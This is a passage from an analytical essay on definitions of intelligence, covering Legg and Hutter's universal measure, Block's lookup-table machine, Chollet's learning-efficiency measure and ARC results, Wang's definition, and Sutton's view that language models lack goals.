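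First, an observer can get the ranking wrong. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses would count as 30 bits if someone had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer, which resembles Dennett's test for patterns, is that it is worth supposing a mind wanted something only if this shortens the complete description of what happened, including the description of what the mind wanted.

Estimating what would have happened by chance is harder. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, one reader noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the chance of coming across one is 1/4 in Berkeley and 1/1,024 in the desert, getting a taco takes 2 bits of optimisation in Berkeley and 10 in the desert. That seems reasonable, but nobody has a general method for finding these default probabilities. The reader also imagined two buttons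 side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first would count as far more optimisation, although both are equally easy to press.

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers using utilities to fix this, by measuring what share of the expected gain over the worst outcome comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But the score then changes if an outcome worse than all the others is added, even one that has no chance of happening.

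Luck is another problem. A system that picks at random from 1,024 equally likely outcomes will average about 1.4 bits, and will occasionally get 10. To measure an ability in McCarthy's sense, we would have to average over many attempts and compare the result with 1.4 rather than zero. Yudkowsky distinguished raw optimisation power from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". His definition adds a requirement of breadth, like Legg and Hutter's, and takes account of the resources used.

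### Whether every goal can be a reward

The Legg-Hutter score covers all goals only if reward can represent all goals. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be well thought of as maximising expected total reward. If this hypothesis and McCarthy's definition of intelligence are both right, a system that is good enough at maximising reward would be intelligent.

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, suggests instead that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. Similarly, AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, discovered new opening sequences in go although nobody rewarded it for openings.

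Silver and colleagues note that one could produce almost any ability by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding a system for each correct sentence. Their hypothesis is more interesting because it says that language and other abilities would appear as a system pursued some other goal. Language models aren't very good evidence for this, since they learn much of their language by predicting text, which is closer to rewarding language directly. But the Legg-Hutter measure doesn't depend on where abilities come from, so it relies only on the earlier hypothesis about representing goals.

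Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the earlier hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles on histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. They proved that a reward based only on the latest observation and action can represent these preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

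- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, it prefers an apple to chocolate.
- **Independence.** If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If a banana comes between the other two in its preferences, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.
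- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, by a factor γ that depends only on that step, but can't reverse which is better.

The first four conditions are the standard ones under which someone's preferences have a utility function. Bowling and colleagues point out that they are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history, because one can define each step's reward as the amount that step raises the utility. With the fifth condition, the agent can receive the right reward without any memory of the past.

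A perfectly ordinary business goal can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible per trip, provided its average energy use is no more than 10 kWh. It has three driving plans:

| Plan | Energy per trip | Earnings per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 kWh | £20 |
| Fast | 12 kWh | £30 |
| Slow | 6 kWh | £15 |

The company prefers steady to fast, because fast breaks the limit. Suppose it has to use the slow plan on half its trips and can choose between steady and fast only for the other half. Slow and steady together average 7 kWh and £17.50, while slow and fast average 9 kWh and £22.50. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers fast, which earns more. No reward can represent this reversal, because a plan with more expected reward by itself also has more when mixed with the same alternative. The company could instead charge itself for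 each kWh, which a reward could easily represent. At £3 per kWh, steady would be better than fast both alone and in the mixture. But this is a different goal, since a sufficiently profitable trip could justify any amount of energy.

The fifth condition is easier to repair. Suppose the nurse likes variety, so she prefers to take the bus home if she cycled to work, and to cycle home if she took the bus. A reward that depends only on the journey home can't represent this, because it would have to favour the bus on some days and the bicycle on others. If she notes how she travelled that morning, a reward that also depends on the note can represent it. Legg and Hutter's environments can base reward on everything that has happened so far, so their score can include this sort of goal.

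Completeness is harder to defend. Some philosophers think that justice and mercy can be incomparable, so that a judge who has to choose between them neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Reward can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or different. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that reward can express only goals that don't involve incomparable or incommensurable values. When a judge has to pass sentence, her choice may not reveal a preference, because she may see it as a way to end the case and choose differently next time without having changed her mind.

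*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also considers psychological evidence that people's choices often violate the standard conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from how someone behaves in pursuing it. This reply is fair if the person would admit to a mistake, but less convincing for the taxi company, which could understand the arithmetic and still want its limit. The reward hypothesis is therefore true of a large class of goals but not of everything people ordinarily call a goal, and the Legg-Hutter score leaves out the rest.

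### A score that no one can calculate

No program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they have given a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if no pattern in it allows a shorter description. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many.

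They suggest generating environment programs at random, testing an agent in each one, and weighting each result by the program's length. They also suggest replacing K with a measure that counts running time as well as length, which a computer can calculate. José Hernández-Orallo used such a measure in the C-test, a set of letter puzzles that he also tried on people. One easy item is "a, d, g, j", which continues with m. The C-test requires only prediction, though, not action.

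The reply is a good defense of the definition, since temperature was a useful idea before anyone had an accurate thermometer. But an approximate test is only useful if people know roughly how far its results are from the true score, and the choice of reference machine makes that hard to judge.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess could describe the game in a few bits, while another might need thousands. If the two environments in the earlier example had K values of 5 and 2 in a different language, instead of 2 and 5, Agent A's score would fall to 0.053 and Agent B's would rise to 0.266, putting Agent B ahead.

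Legg and Hutter knew that the measure depends on the choice of machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, so long as the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the machine is constrained in some way.

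Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the problem was much worse than Hutter had first thought. They describe a machine that puts most of the weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some chosen rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. An AIXI that uses this machine will obey the rule unless it already expects very little reward. It can't learn that the threat is empty, because this world and the normal one look identical until it disobeys. For example, if the rule for predicting a series of 0s and 1s is right only a third of the time, AIXI will keep following it and do worse than if it tossed a coin.

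AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum when its own machine differs from the one used for scoring. Even a rule as simple as "do nothing" can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scoring machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective" for this reason.

These machines are hard to dismiss as absurd, because they aren't that far from ordinary ones. If AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the machine that Leike and Hutter started with. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the rule, but "do nothing" is a short rule. A limit on the length of translations would therefore have to be quite strict to exclude the rigged machine. It would also require choosing an ordinary machine to translate to and from, so, as *Nonparametric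 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, such limits only move the choice elsewhere. Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by working out how easily each one imitates the others, but the probabilities he was looking for do not exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the dependence on this choice as a limitation of AIXI.

Machines that only predict have less of this problem. A bad starting assumption leads to a limited number of errors, because they see the correct answer whatever they predicted. But an agent that never tries an action doesn't find out what would have followed. One remedy is to make AIXI explore more, though this can lead it to try things it has good reason to think are disastrous.

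Some comparisons still depend little on the choice of machine. On any machine people are likely to choose, the learner with the longer memory will beat an agent that acts at random, and Legg and Hutter found that the ranking of their simple agents wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine. But close comparisons, such as whether a particular person is more intelligent than a particular program, could easily depend on the machine.

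### When all environments count equally

No agent could do better than chance if all environments counted equally, though that might seem fairer than favouring simple ones. Suppose someone hides a prize on the left or the right three times in a row, and the agent guesses each time and then sees where it was. There are eight possible sequences. If they all count equally, an agent that has found the prize on the left twice has learned nothing about where it will be next, because left-left-left counts as much as left-left-right. Every method of guessing therefore wins 1.5 prizes on average.

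If the two simplest sequences, all left and all right, have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each, an agent that always guesses the last place it saw the prize will win 1.83 prizes on average. One that always guesses the opposite place will win 1.17. Learning helps only because the environments with a pattern have more weight.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, after work by David Wolpert and William Macready, and critics have argued that they make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems assume equal weights, which their formula doesn't use. That is correct, but it means that how agents score relative to each other depends almost entirely on the formula's preference for simplicity. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of their measure with finitely many states, and took it as a reason to look for a less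 abstract measure. Leike and Hutter also showed that, without weights, no agent beats any other in every environment, because for every way of behaving, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes the alternatives.

The best defence of the weights is probably that the actual world is full of regularities. The sun rises every day, and unsupported objects fall. People who expect simple patterns to continue have done well so far, although their success depends on the universe they live in and logic does not guarantee it.

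### Possible environments and real ones

If the weights are justified by the actual world, it is reasonable to ask why an agent's success in other worlds should matter. A nurse's world of roads, patients and colleagues would take an enormous program to describe, so her success there would add almost nothing to her Legg-Hutter score, while success in tiny games like the one with the slide would add a great deal. Legg and Hutter admit that people might not score very well compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

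They argue that an agent with a very high score would be powerful in this world too. Their reasons are that known physics appears to be computable and that the agent would do well in most computable environments that aren't too complex. This is plausible near the top of the scale, but much less so in the middle. The basic learner with its table of rewards outscores Deep Blue, yet it would be useless on a hospital ward, where it would almost never see exactly the same thing twice.

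Researchers can instead test systems on tasks that people care about, such as writing software or diagnosing illness. Their choice of tasks will reflect their own interests, but anyone can see which tasks they chose and argue for changing them. François Chollet and Pei Wang would judge both a system's results and how it gets them.

Kurzweil's claim is about what intelligence can do in our universe, so a score averaged over all possible universes is only indirect evidence for it. Optimisation power is more relevant because it compares what a system brings about in our universe with what would have happened without it.

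## Whether the way a goal is achieved matters

A student who memorises a stolen answer sheet can get full marks in an exam without understanding any of the questions. Her marks are poor evidence of her intelligence, but a definition based on achieving goals seems to ignore how she got them. Philosophers have mostly discussed this objection through an imaginary machine that stores an answer to everything anyone could say to it.

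### A machine with a reply to everything

The American philosopher Ned Block described the machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagined an hour-long Turing test in which a judge and the machine take turns typing one sentence.

1. Before the test, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
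2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour.

The machine gives a sensible reply whatever the judge types, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He claimed only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count, and accepted that intelligent processing could be unlike ours. In his view, if Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

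McDermott (2013) says in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that McCarthy had already mentioned the lookup table in passing in 1956. That same year, McCarthy and Claude Shannon wrote that a definition of thinking has to take account of how a machine arrives at its responses. McCarthy's later definition of intelligence has no such requirement. It includes the word "computational", but searching a list is computation too, so the word doesn't exclude a lookup table.

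Sutton's addition doesn't exclude the machine either. A judge can predict its answers fairly well by expecting it to reply like a sensible aunt, while predicting them from its list would be hopeless. By Sutton's test, the machine has the goal of replying sensibly, and it achieves that goal every time. Anyone who accepts the combined definition has to say the machine is intelligent, at least at conversation, or explain why the example doesn't matter.

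### How large the table would be

Block took from the psychologist George Miller an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block also described a version that needs far less storage because it keeps only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, only those 50 multiply the possibilities, which leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. That is still far too many to store in practice, since the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

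In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation the laws of physics would let such a machine sustain. He assumed 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word. An hour of conversation then contains 60,000 bits, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶², possible conversations of that length. This is far more than Block's figure because Shieber assumed six times as many words and about twice as much information in each.

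Each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000, so even vast storage runs out quickly. Most of Shieber's calculations generously allow one bit in each Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across.

| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The size of the universe | 36.6 seconds |
| Ten times that radius | 37.2 seconds |
| Any size, if signals have to cross the store in time to be useful | About 27 seconds |
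| The same, with a stricter limit from theories of quantum gravity | About 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

At 200 words a minute, a machine the size of the universe would thus run out of replies after about 120 words of conversation.

Block had already replied to this sort of objection. He argued that his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is, and that a single logically possible counterexample refutes such an account, even if nobody could build it. He also imagined a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so that a table of any size would fit inside a head. More practically, he suggested restricting the test to Basic English, which has only 850 words, and combining a smaller table with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid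 of everybody", the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It was only about 200 lines long, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

The tricks are a weaker reply than the argument about logical possibility. Fooling a trusting person for a few minutes is much easier than satisfying a determined judge for an hour, and nobody has shown that simple tricks could extend a few seconds of stored conversation to an hour of good replies. A program that managed this would have to handle a huge number of remarks its programmers had never considered, so it would no longer be obvious that it was as stupid as a toaster.

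The table's logical possibility is a serious problem for McCarthy's definition if the definition is meant to fit every imaginable case. But McCarthy said he had no solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to human intelligence, and Sutton's test is explicitly about which description is useful. If a definition only has to cover systems that can exist in this universe, a table that can't exist does little to undermine it.

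### Whose intelligence it is

Some people, including Block, would grant that the conversation shows intelligence but credit it to whoever wrote the table. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it, and colleagues would praise that programmer, not the machine. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them.

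But crediting the table's authors can't fully explain why the machine is unintelligent, because Block thought it would be just as unintelligent if the table had come together by cosmic accident, with no author. In his view, the machine is unintelligent because its own processing is so elementary.

McDermott doubts that anyone could be so sure. Programmers often make a program faster by working out some results in advance and storing them. Suppose researchers had an intelligent program that modelled a human mind, and they applied automatic steps of this kind until only a table remained, an "optimized" version of the program. McDermott argues that people should credit the table with whatever mental states they would credit to the original, and that it would be just as intelligent but have a shorter lifespan.

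This shows that a table isn't necessarily a collection of tricks, but it is less convincing as proof that the table thinks. Optimising a program preserves its replies, but whether it also preserves intelligence is disputed. A recording of a pianist preserves every note she played, yet nobody thinks the recording can play the piano. Unlike the recording, though, the table can respond to requests, at least for an hour.

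Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the table more directly, arguing that whether a system has beliefs, desires and intelligence depends only on how its outputs depend on its inputs. One of his arguments is that natural selection favoured brains because they made bodies behave in advantageous ways, and what happens inside a brain affects behaviour only through the brain's outputs. He infers that the traits brains evolved to have, including intelligence, are traits of the relation between input and output.

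Pelczar also answers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who objected that the machine is static because its authors wrote everything down beforehand. He replies that its later responses do depend on what has happened to it, since earlier inputs determine which part of the table it uses next. He adds that he would still have had a mind if a demon had written down every possible state of his brain before he was born.

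The evolutionary argument seems to overlook the importance of brain size. Pelczar treats saving energy as a secondary aim of evolution, but he acknowledges that a brain that worked like Block's machine would be larger than the universe. Evolution had to produce good behaviour with about a kilogram of tissue, which is only possible if the brain can deal with new situations using methods that apply to many of them.

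Another reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts, not its inner process. This has some merit when the conversation turns to events outside the room. A judge could ask about this morning's news, which the programmers couldn't have known. Block answers that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know it either. But a castaway who heard the news could go on using it for years, whereas the machine can't reply to anything after the first hour.

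### Putting a limit on the cost

A natural fix is to require that the system reach its results efficiently. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Dennett proposed adding this condition to the definition, and Block replied with a dilemma. If "avert" means postponing the explosion for long enough, a large lookup table might qualify as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not, because human thinking may also become unmanageable when a problem gets long enough.

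Block's dilemma is a problem for a sharp boundary between intelligent and unintelligent systems, but McCarthy and Sutton never wanted one. If intelligence comes in degrees, a system could count as more intelligent the fewer resources it needs for a given result. Block has a better objection to this version. He describes a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and it needs no more equipment to predict a year of replies than an hour of them. In his view, it would be calculating paths and not thinking. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this, and the case is much less obvious than that of the table.

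### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made economy central to a definition of intelligence, but he was mainly concerned with saving information, not energy or computing time. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a particular task by building in the solution or supplying unlimited training data. For example, a program could play a video game by storing a huge number of situations, each with a good action, and copying the action from the one most like the current situation. With enough examples it would play well, but it would be useless at anything else.

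One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task adds

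skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

to a system's score. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system couldn't get from what it started with and the simplest program that does well in training. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that was already in the system before training. Experience is the relevant information that training offers and the system doesn't yet have. If a slow learner has to meet the same fact many times, it counts each time. Chollet measures all of these by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, averages over the ways training might go, and gives more weight to tasks that people value.

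Here are three systems that end up equally good at the same task:

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.225 |
| Program with the solution built in | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The quick learner scores 0.9 (0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5), four times the slow learner's 0.225 (0.9 × 0.5 / 2.0). The last program scores zero because it was already prepared for everything in the task, and Block's machine would score zero for the same reason. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, and that the intelligence was in the engineer's work of finding the solution.

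Learning efficiency is valuable mostly because it predicts results on tasks that nobody has tried yet. If two doctors diagnose a disease equally well, a patient has no reason to care that one of them needed twice as many years of training. But a hospital that expects a new disease next winter should care a great deal, because the doctor who learned faster will probably learn to diagnose the new disease sooner.

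Oddly, the measure also scores an experienced engineer who solves a new problem using thirty years of knowledge lower than a beginner who reaches the same solution with very little, though most people would rather have the engineer build their bridge. The formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, because it requires finding the shortest possible programs, which nobody can do. Chollet wanted a definition that would point research in a useful direction, and he doesn't claim that his is the only true one.

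### What the ARC results show

To make the idea testable, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. The puzzles require only knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet thinks people are born with. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments.

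When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose similarly, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

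In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence showed that deep learning systems were little more than sophisticated versions of the program that copies the nearest stored example. He allowed that later methods might generalise better, but said that beating people at a familiar game wouldn't prove it. He asked instead for evidence of success at unfamiliar tasks, which current models provide.

The results are weaker evidence about which definition is right. An ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure how much relevant knowledge a model had before it started, and the models had trained on vast amounts of text and code. A model could reach 79% by learning very efficiently, or by learning moderately efficiently and already knowing a great deal. Chollet's formula would score two such models differently, while McCarthy's definition would treat them alike.

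GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also show that it matters what one counts as part of the system. The model and its adapted setup together solve all the environments, which is enough for someone who wants them solved. But to measure learning efficiency, one has to ask how much of the extra 29.7 points came from knowledge that engineers put into the setup.

But ARC also tests the ability to achieve goals. Its scores count successes, and its tasks are new to the solver so that learning can be distinguished from stored skill. A defender of McCarthy's definition could accept every ARC score as evidence and point out that "the ability to achieve goals" has always included goals one hasn't encountered before.

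### Wang's definition

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, puts even less weight on results. His paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system working under these limits has limited speed and memory, has to respond in time to tasks that may arrive at any moment, and can't refuse a task for being unfamiliar. It therefore can't rely on a procedure that is sure to give the right answer, and has to do the best it can with its past experience.

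A nurse on a busy ward works with insufficient knowledge and resources for most of her shift. A pocket calculator never does, because it has a correct procedure for every sum it accepts, so Wang would say it has no intelligence, however many sums it gets right. For him, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", rather than failure. Block's machine is an extreme example, since its programmers have given it enough knowledge for every case and enough storage to hold that knowledge.

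Wang also says that adaptation is the attempt, not its consequence. If the nurse reorganises her rounds because Mondays have always been busy, the change is adaptive even if this Monday is quiet. This is sensible for single cases, and McCarthy can agree, because an ability doesn't have to succeed every time. They disagree about a system whose world keeps changing so fast that its experience never helps. Wang would still call it intelligent if it adjusts in the right way, although he admits that neither intelligence nor instinct works in such a world. By McCarthy's definition, it would have lost its intelligence, or at least have none with respect to that world.

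Wang's definition would make Kurzweil's claim much harder to defend, because if a system can be fully intelligent and fail at everything, intelligence doesn't guarantee any power. Wang also argues that if intelligence is a set of principles for coping with limited knowledge, a machine that follows them could solve more problems than we can without having a higher kind of intelligence.

He judges definitions by four criteria, which he adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on probability:

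- **Similarity.** The definition should roughly fit what people already mean. It should apply to a normal human being, allow for other kinds of intelligence, and leave out things that nobody calls intelligent.
- **Exactness.** It should draw a clear line or, if intelligence comes in degrees, help to determine the degree.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should guide research, for instance by showing which features of the human mind a machine needs.
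- **Simplicity.** It should be easy to use.

McCarthy's definition is very simple. It is also quite fruitful, since much of reinforcement learning consists of working out its consequences, but it fits ordinary usage less well. Wang complains that if every kind of problem-solving counts, AI becomes another name for computer science, and that if only problems needing a human mind count, each one stops counting as soon as a machine solves it. Treating intelligence as a matter of degree helps, since a sorting program can then have a tiny amount. Wang's own definition is closer to ordinary usage here but less exact, because it doesn't say how to measure the quality of an adaptation apart from its results.

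In a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, 58.6% of 567 respondents agreed with Wang's definition, though someone who agrees with it may also agree with McCarthy's.

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of replies to Wang, including the commentary in which Sutton defended McCarthy's definition. Shane Legg, who also replied, had long disagreed with Wang about resources. Wang quotes Legg and Hutter's 2007 view that adding resource limits to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong". A good argument for their view is that if engineers gave an intelligent system enough memory and speed for everything it had to do, it would perform at least as well as before, and it would be strange to say that the upgrade had destroyed its intelligence. Wang can answer, probably correctly, that no real system will ever be in that position.

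The title of Peter Stone's reply calls for "a broader, more inclusive definition". Stone had chaired the panel behind a 2016 Stanford report on AI, which used Nils Nilsson's description of intelligence as what enables something "to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". This is close to McCarthy's view, since whether something functions appropriately depends largely on the results. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin's title contrasts "resilient experts" with "fragile geniuses". The contrast is a useful warning for anyone who measures success at tasks, because a system that does one job in almost any conditions could have the same average score as one that does many jobs only in ideal conditions, even though the two would be good for different things.

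### The case for judging by results

A definition based on results can apply to almost anything. An octopus that changes colour to match a reef, a chess program and a company that enters a new market work in very different ways, but we can ask what each one achieves and in what range of circumstances. Chollet observes that companies, markets and biological evolution fit the usual goal-based definitions, and he thinks people refuse to call them intelligent only because they aren't human enough. Wang points out that flying and flying like a bird are different engineering aims, and that engineers who confused them would rule out many good aircraft.

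Results are also much easier to check than methods. Anyone can count a program's wins, but experts may disagree for years about whether its processing is rich enough to count as intelligent. Block is vague about what richness means. He suggests that it may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and says he wishes he could say more.

A bad method can produce a single impressive result, but it usually shows up over a wider range of tests. The man who plays two grandmasters by copying each one's moves against the other will lose if one of them goes home. The student with the stolen answers will fail if the examiner changes the questions, and OpenAI Five lost once the public had tried enough strategies against it. These tests work like James's obstacle, but they show how far an ability extends instead of whether something has a goal.

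The complete lookup table is the exception, because Block stipulated that it would do as well as a person on every test of a given length, so its results could never reveal its method. But such a table is physically impossible for conversations longer than about half a minute, so any real system that succeeds across a wide range of new tasks must be doing something better than looking up the answers. For systems that can exist, the method matters mainly as evidence of what else they could do.

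Sutton took a similar view of method in his 2001 note *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, which urged researchers to give AI systems responsibility for their own decisions. He complained that the field was too pleased with systems that worked well because their designers had understood a particular problem. He wrote that producing a better system wasn't enough for AI, because "it matters how the system was made". This seems to directly contradict his later definition, in which only outcomes and their usefulness to an observer count.

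Sutton said his reason was ultimately practical: a system that relies too much on tuning by hand can't grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. This is advice about how to build systems that will achieve more, which removes most of the conflict with measuring intelligence by what systems achieve. If two systems had the same abilities in every situation, now and later, his 2001 argument would give no reason to call one more intelligent because it had taught itself while programmers had written the other by hand.

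## Whether there can be intelligence without goals

Sutton holds that a system must have a goal to be intelligent, however it is made. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that large language models have no goals, so by his definition they aren't intelligent. This is surprising because he thinks a thermostat can have a goal. Some of his opponents reply that a system can be intelligent simply by understanding things or predicting them well. An older objection is that achieving goals isn't enough, because an intelligent being would also choose good ones.

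### Sutton's exchange with Patel

Patel and Sutton first disagreed about what language models learn from. Patel suggested that a program able to imitate so much human writing must contain a model of the world. Sutton replied that such programs imitate people, and that it is the people who have the model. In his view, a language model can predict what someone would say but not what will happen. He added that nothing in its training makes one remark right, whereas a chess move is right if it helps to win.

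Sutton then quoted McCarthy's definition and said that without goals "you're just a behaving system". Patel answered that language models do have a goal, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton said that this isn't a goal because "it doesn't change the world". He argued that predicting tokens has no influence on which ones arrive. Patel agreed that it wasn't a goal about the external world, but Sutton didn't consider it a substantive goal at all.

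He was right that the model's predictions have no influence on the text during the first stage of training. Suppose the model has seen all but the last word of "The capital of France is Paris". If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, its penalty is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, and if it gives 0.9, the penalty is only 0.15 bits. The training program adjusts the model's internal settings, or weights, to make such penalties smaller on average, but the last word is "Paris" whatever the model predicts.

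It is less clear that a goal has to involve changing anything. A weather forecaster can't affect tomorrow's rain, yet she tries to be accurate, and her employer can predict much of what she does at work from that aim. Sutton dropped McCarthy's phrase "in the world", which might have helped him here.

His answer also applies only to training. Less than a minute earlier, he had told Patel that the next token is what the model should say, "what the actions should be". That describes a model in use well, because the model produces the tokens itself, each token affects what it writes next, and a person may act on the output or a computer may run it.

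Patel then suggested that a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, a competition for school students, must have had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while people and machines have to learn about the physical world from experience. In mathematics, he said, the models "can have a goal to find the proof", and somebody gives them that goal in some way.

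This is a large concession, because it means that a language model can have a goal and that the goal can come from someone else. It also fits a distinction Sutton drew in an earlier interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), between a system that is told what to do and one that has to figure it out. A model asked to prove a theorem is given the goal but has to work out the steps.

### Training on text and training on tasks

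Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, and much of this later training rewards results. *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* (黄, 2026), a report on one of Sutton's talks, describes a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares them. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem and a checker accepts two. If a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In a simplified version of the method, the program makes the two correct solutions more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and the other six less likely, with a strength of 0.25. This training therefore defines a right answer and scores the model on what it wrote.

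In a talk described in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton argued that discovery requires producing different options, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He said pure text generation lacks the evaluation step, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". But he called some systems that do evaluate their options "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes programs and is built on a language model.

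James's test can help distinguish the two kinds of model. Suppose someone gives a model half of a student's solution, with a wrong sign in the third line. A model that only continues text should carry on as such documents usually do, and so probably reach a wrong answer. One that is seeking the correct answer should go back and fix the sign. Patel described similar behavior in models that start on a mathematics problem, write that their approach is wrong, and begin again. The test is imperfect because some documents in the training text also contain corrections.

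### The user's point of view

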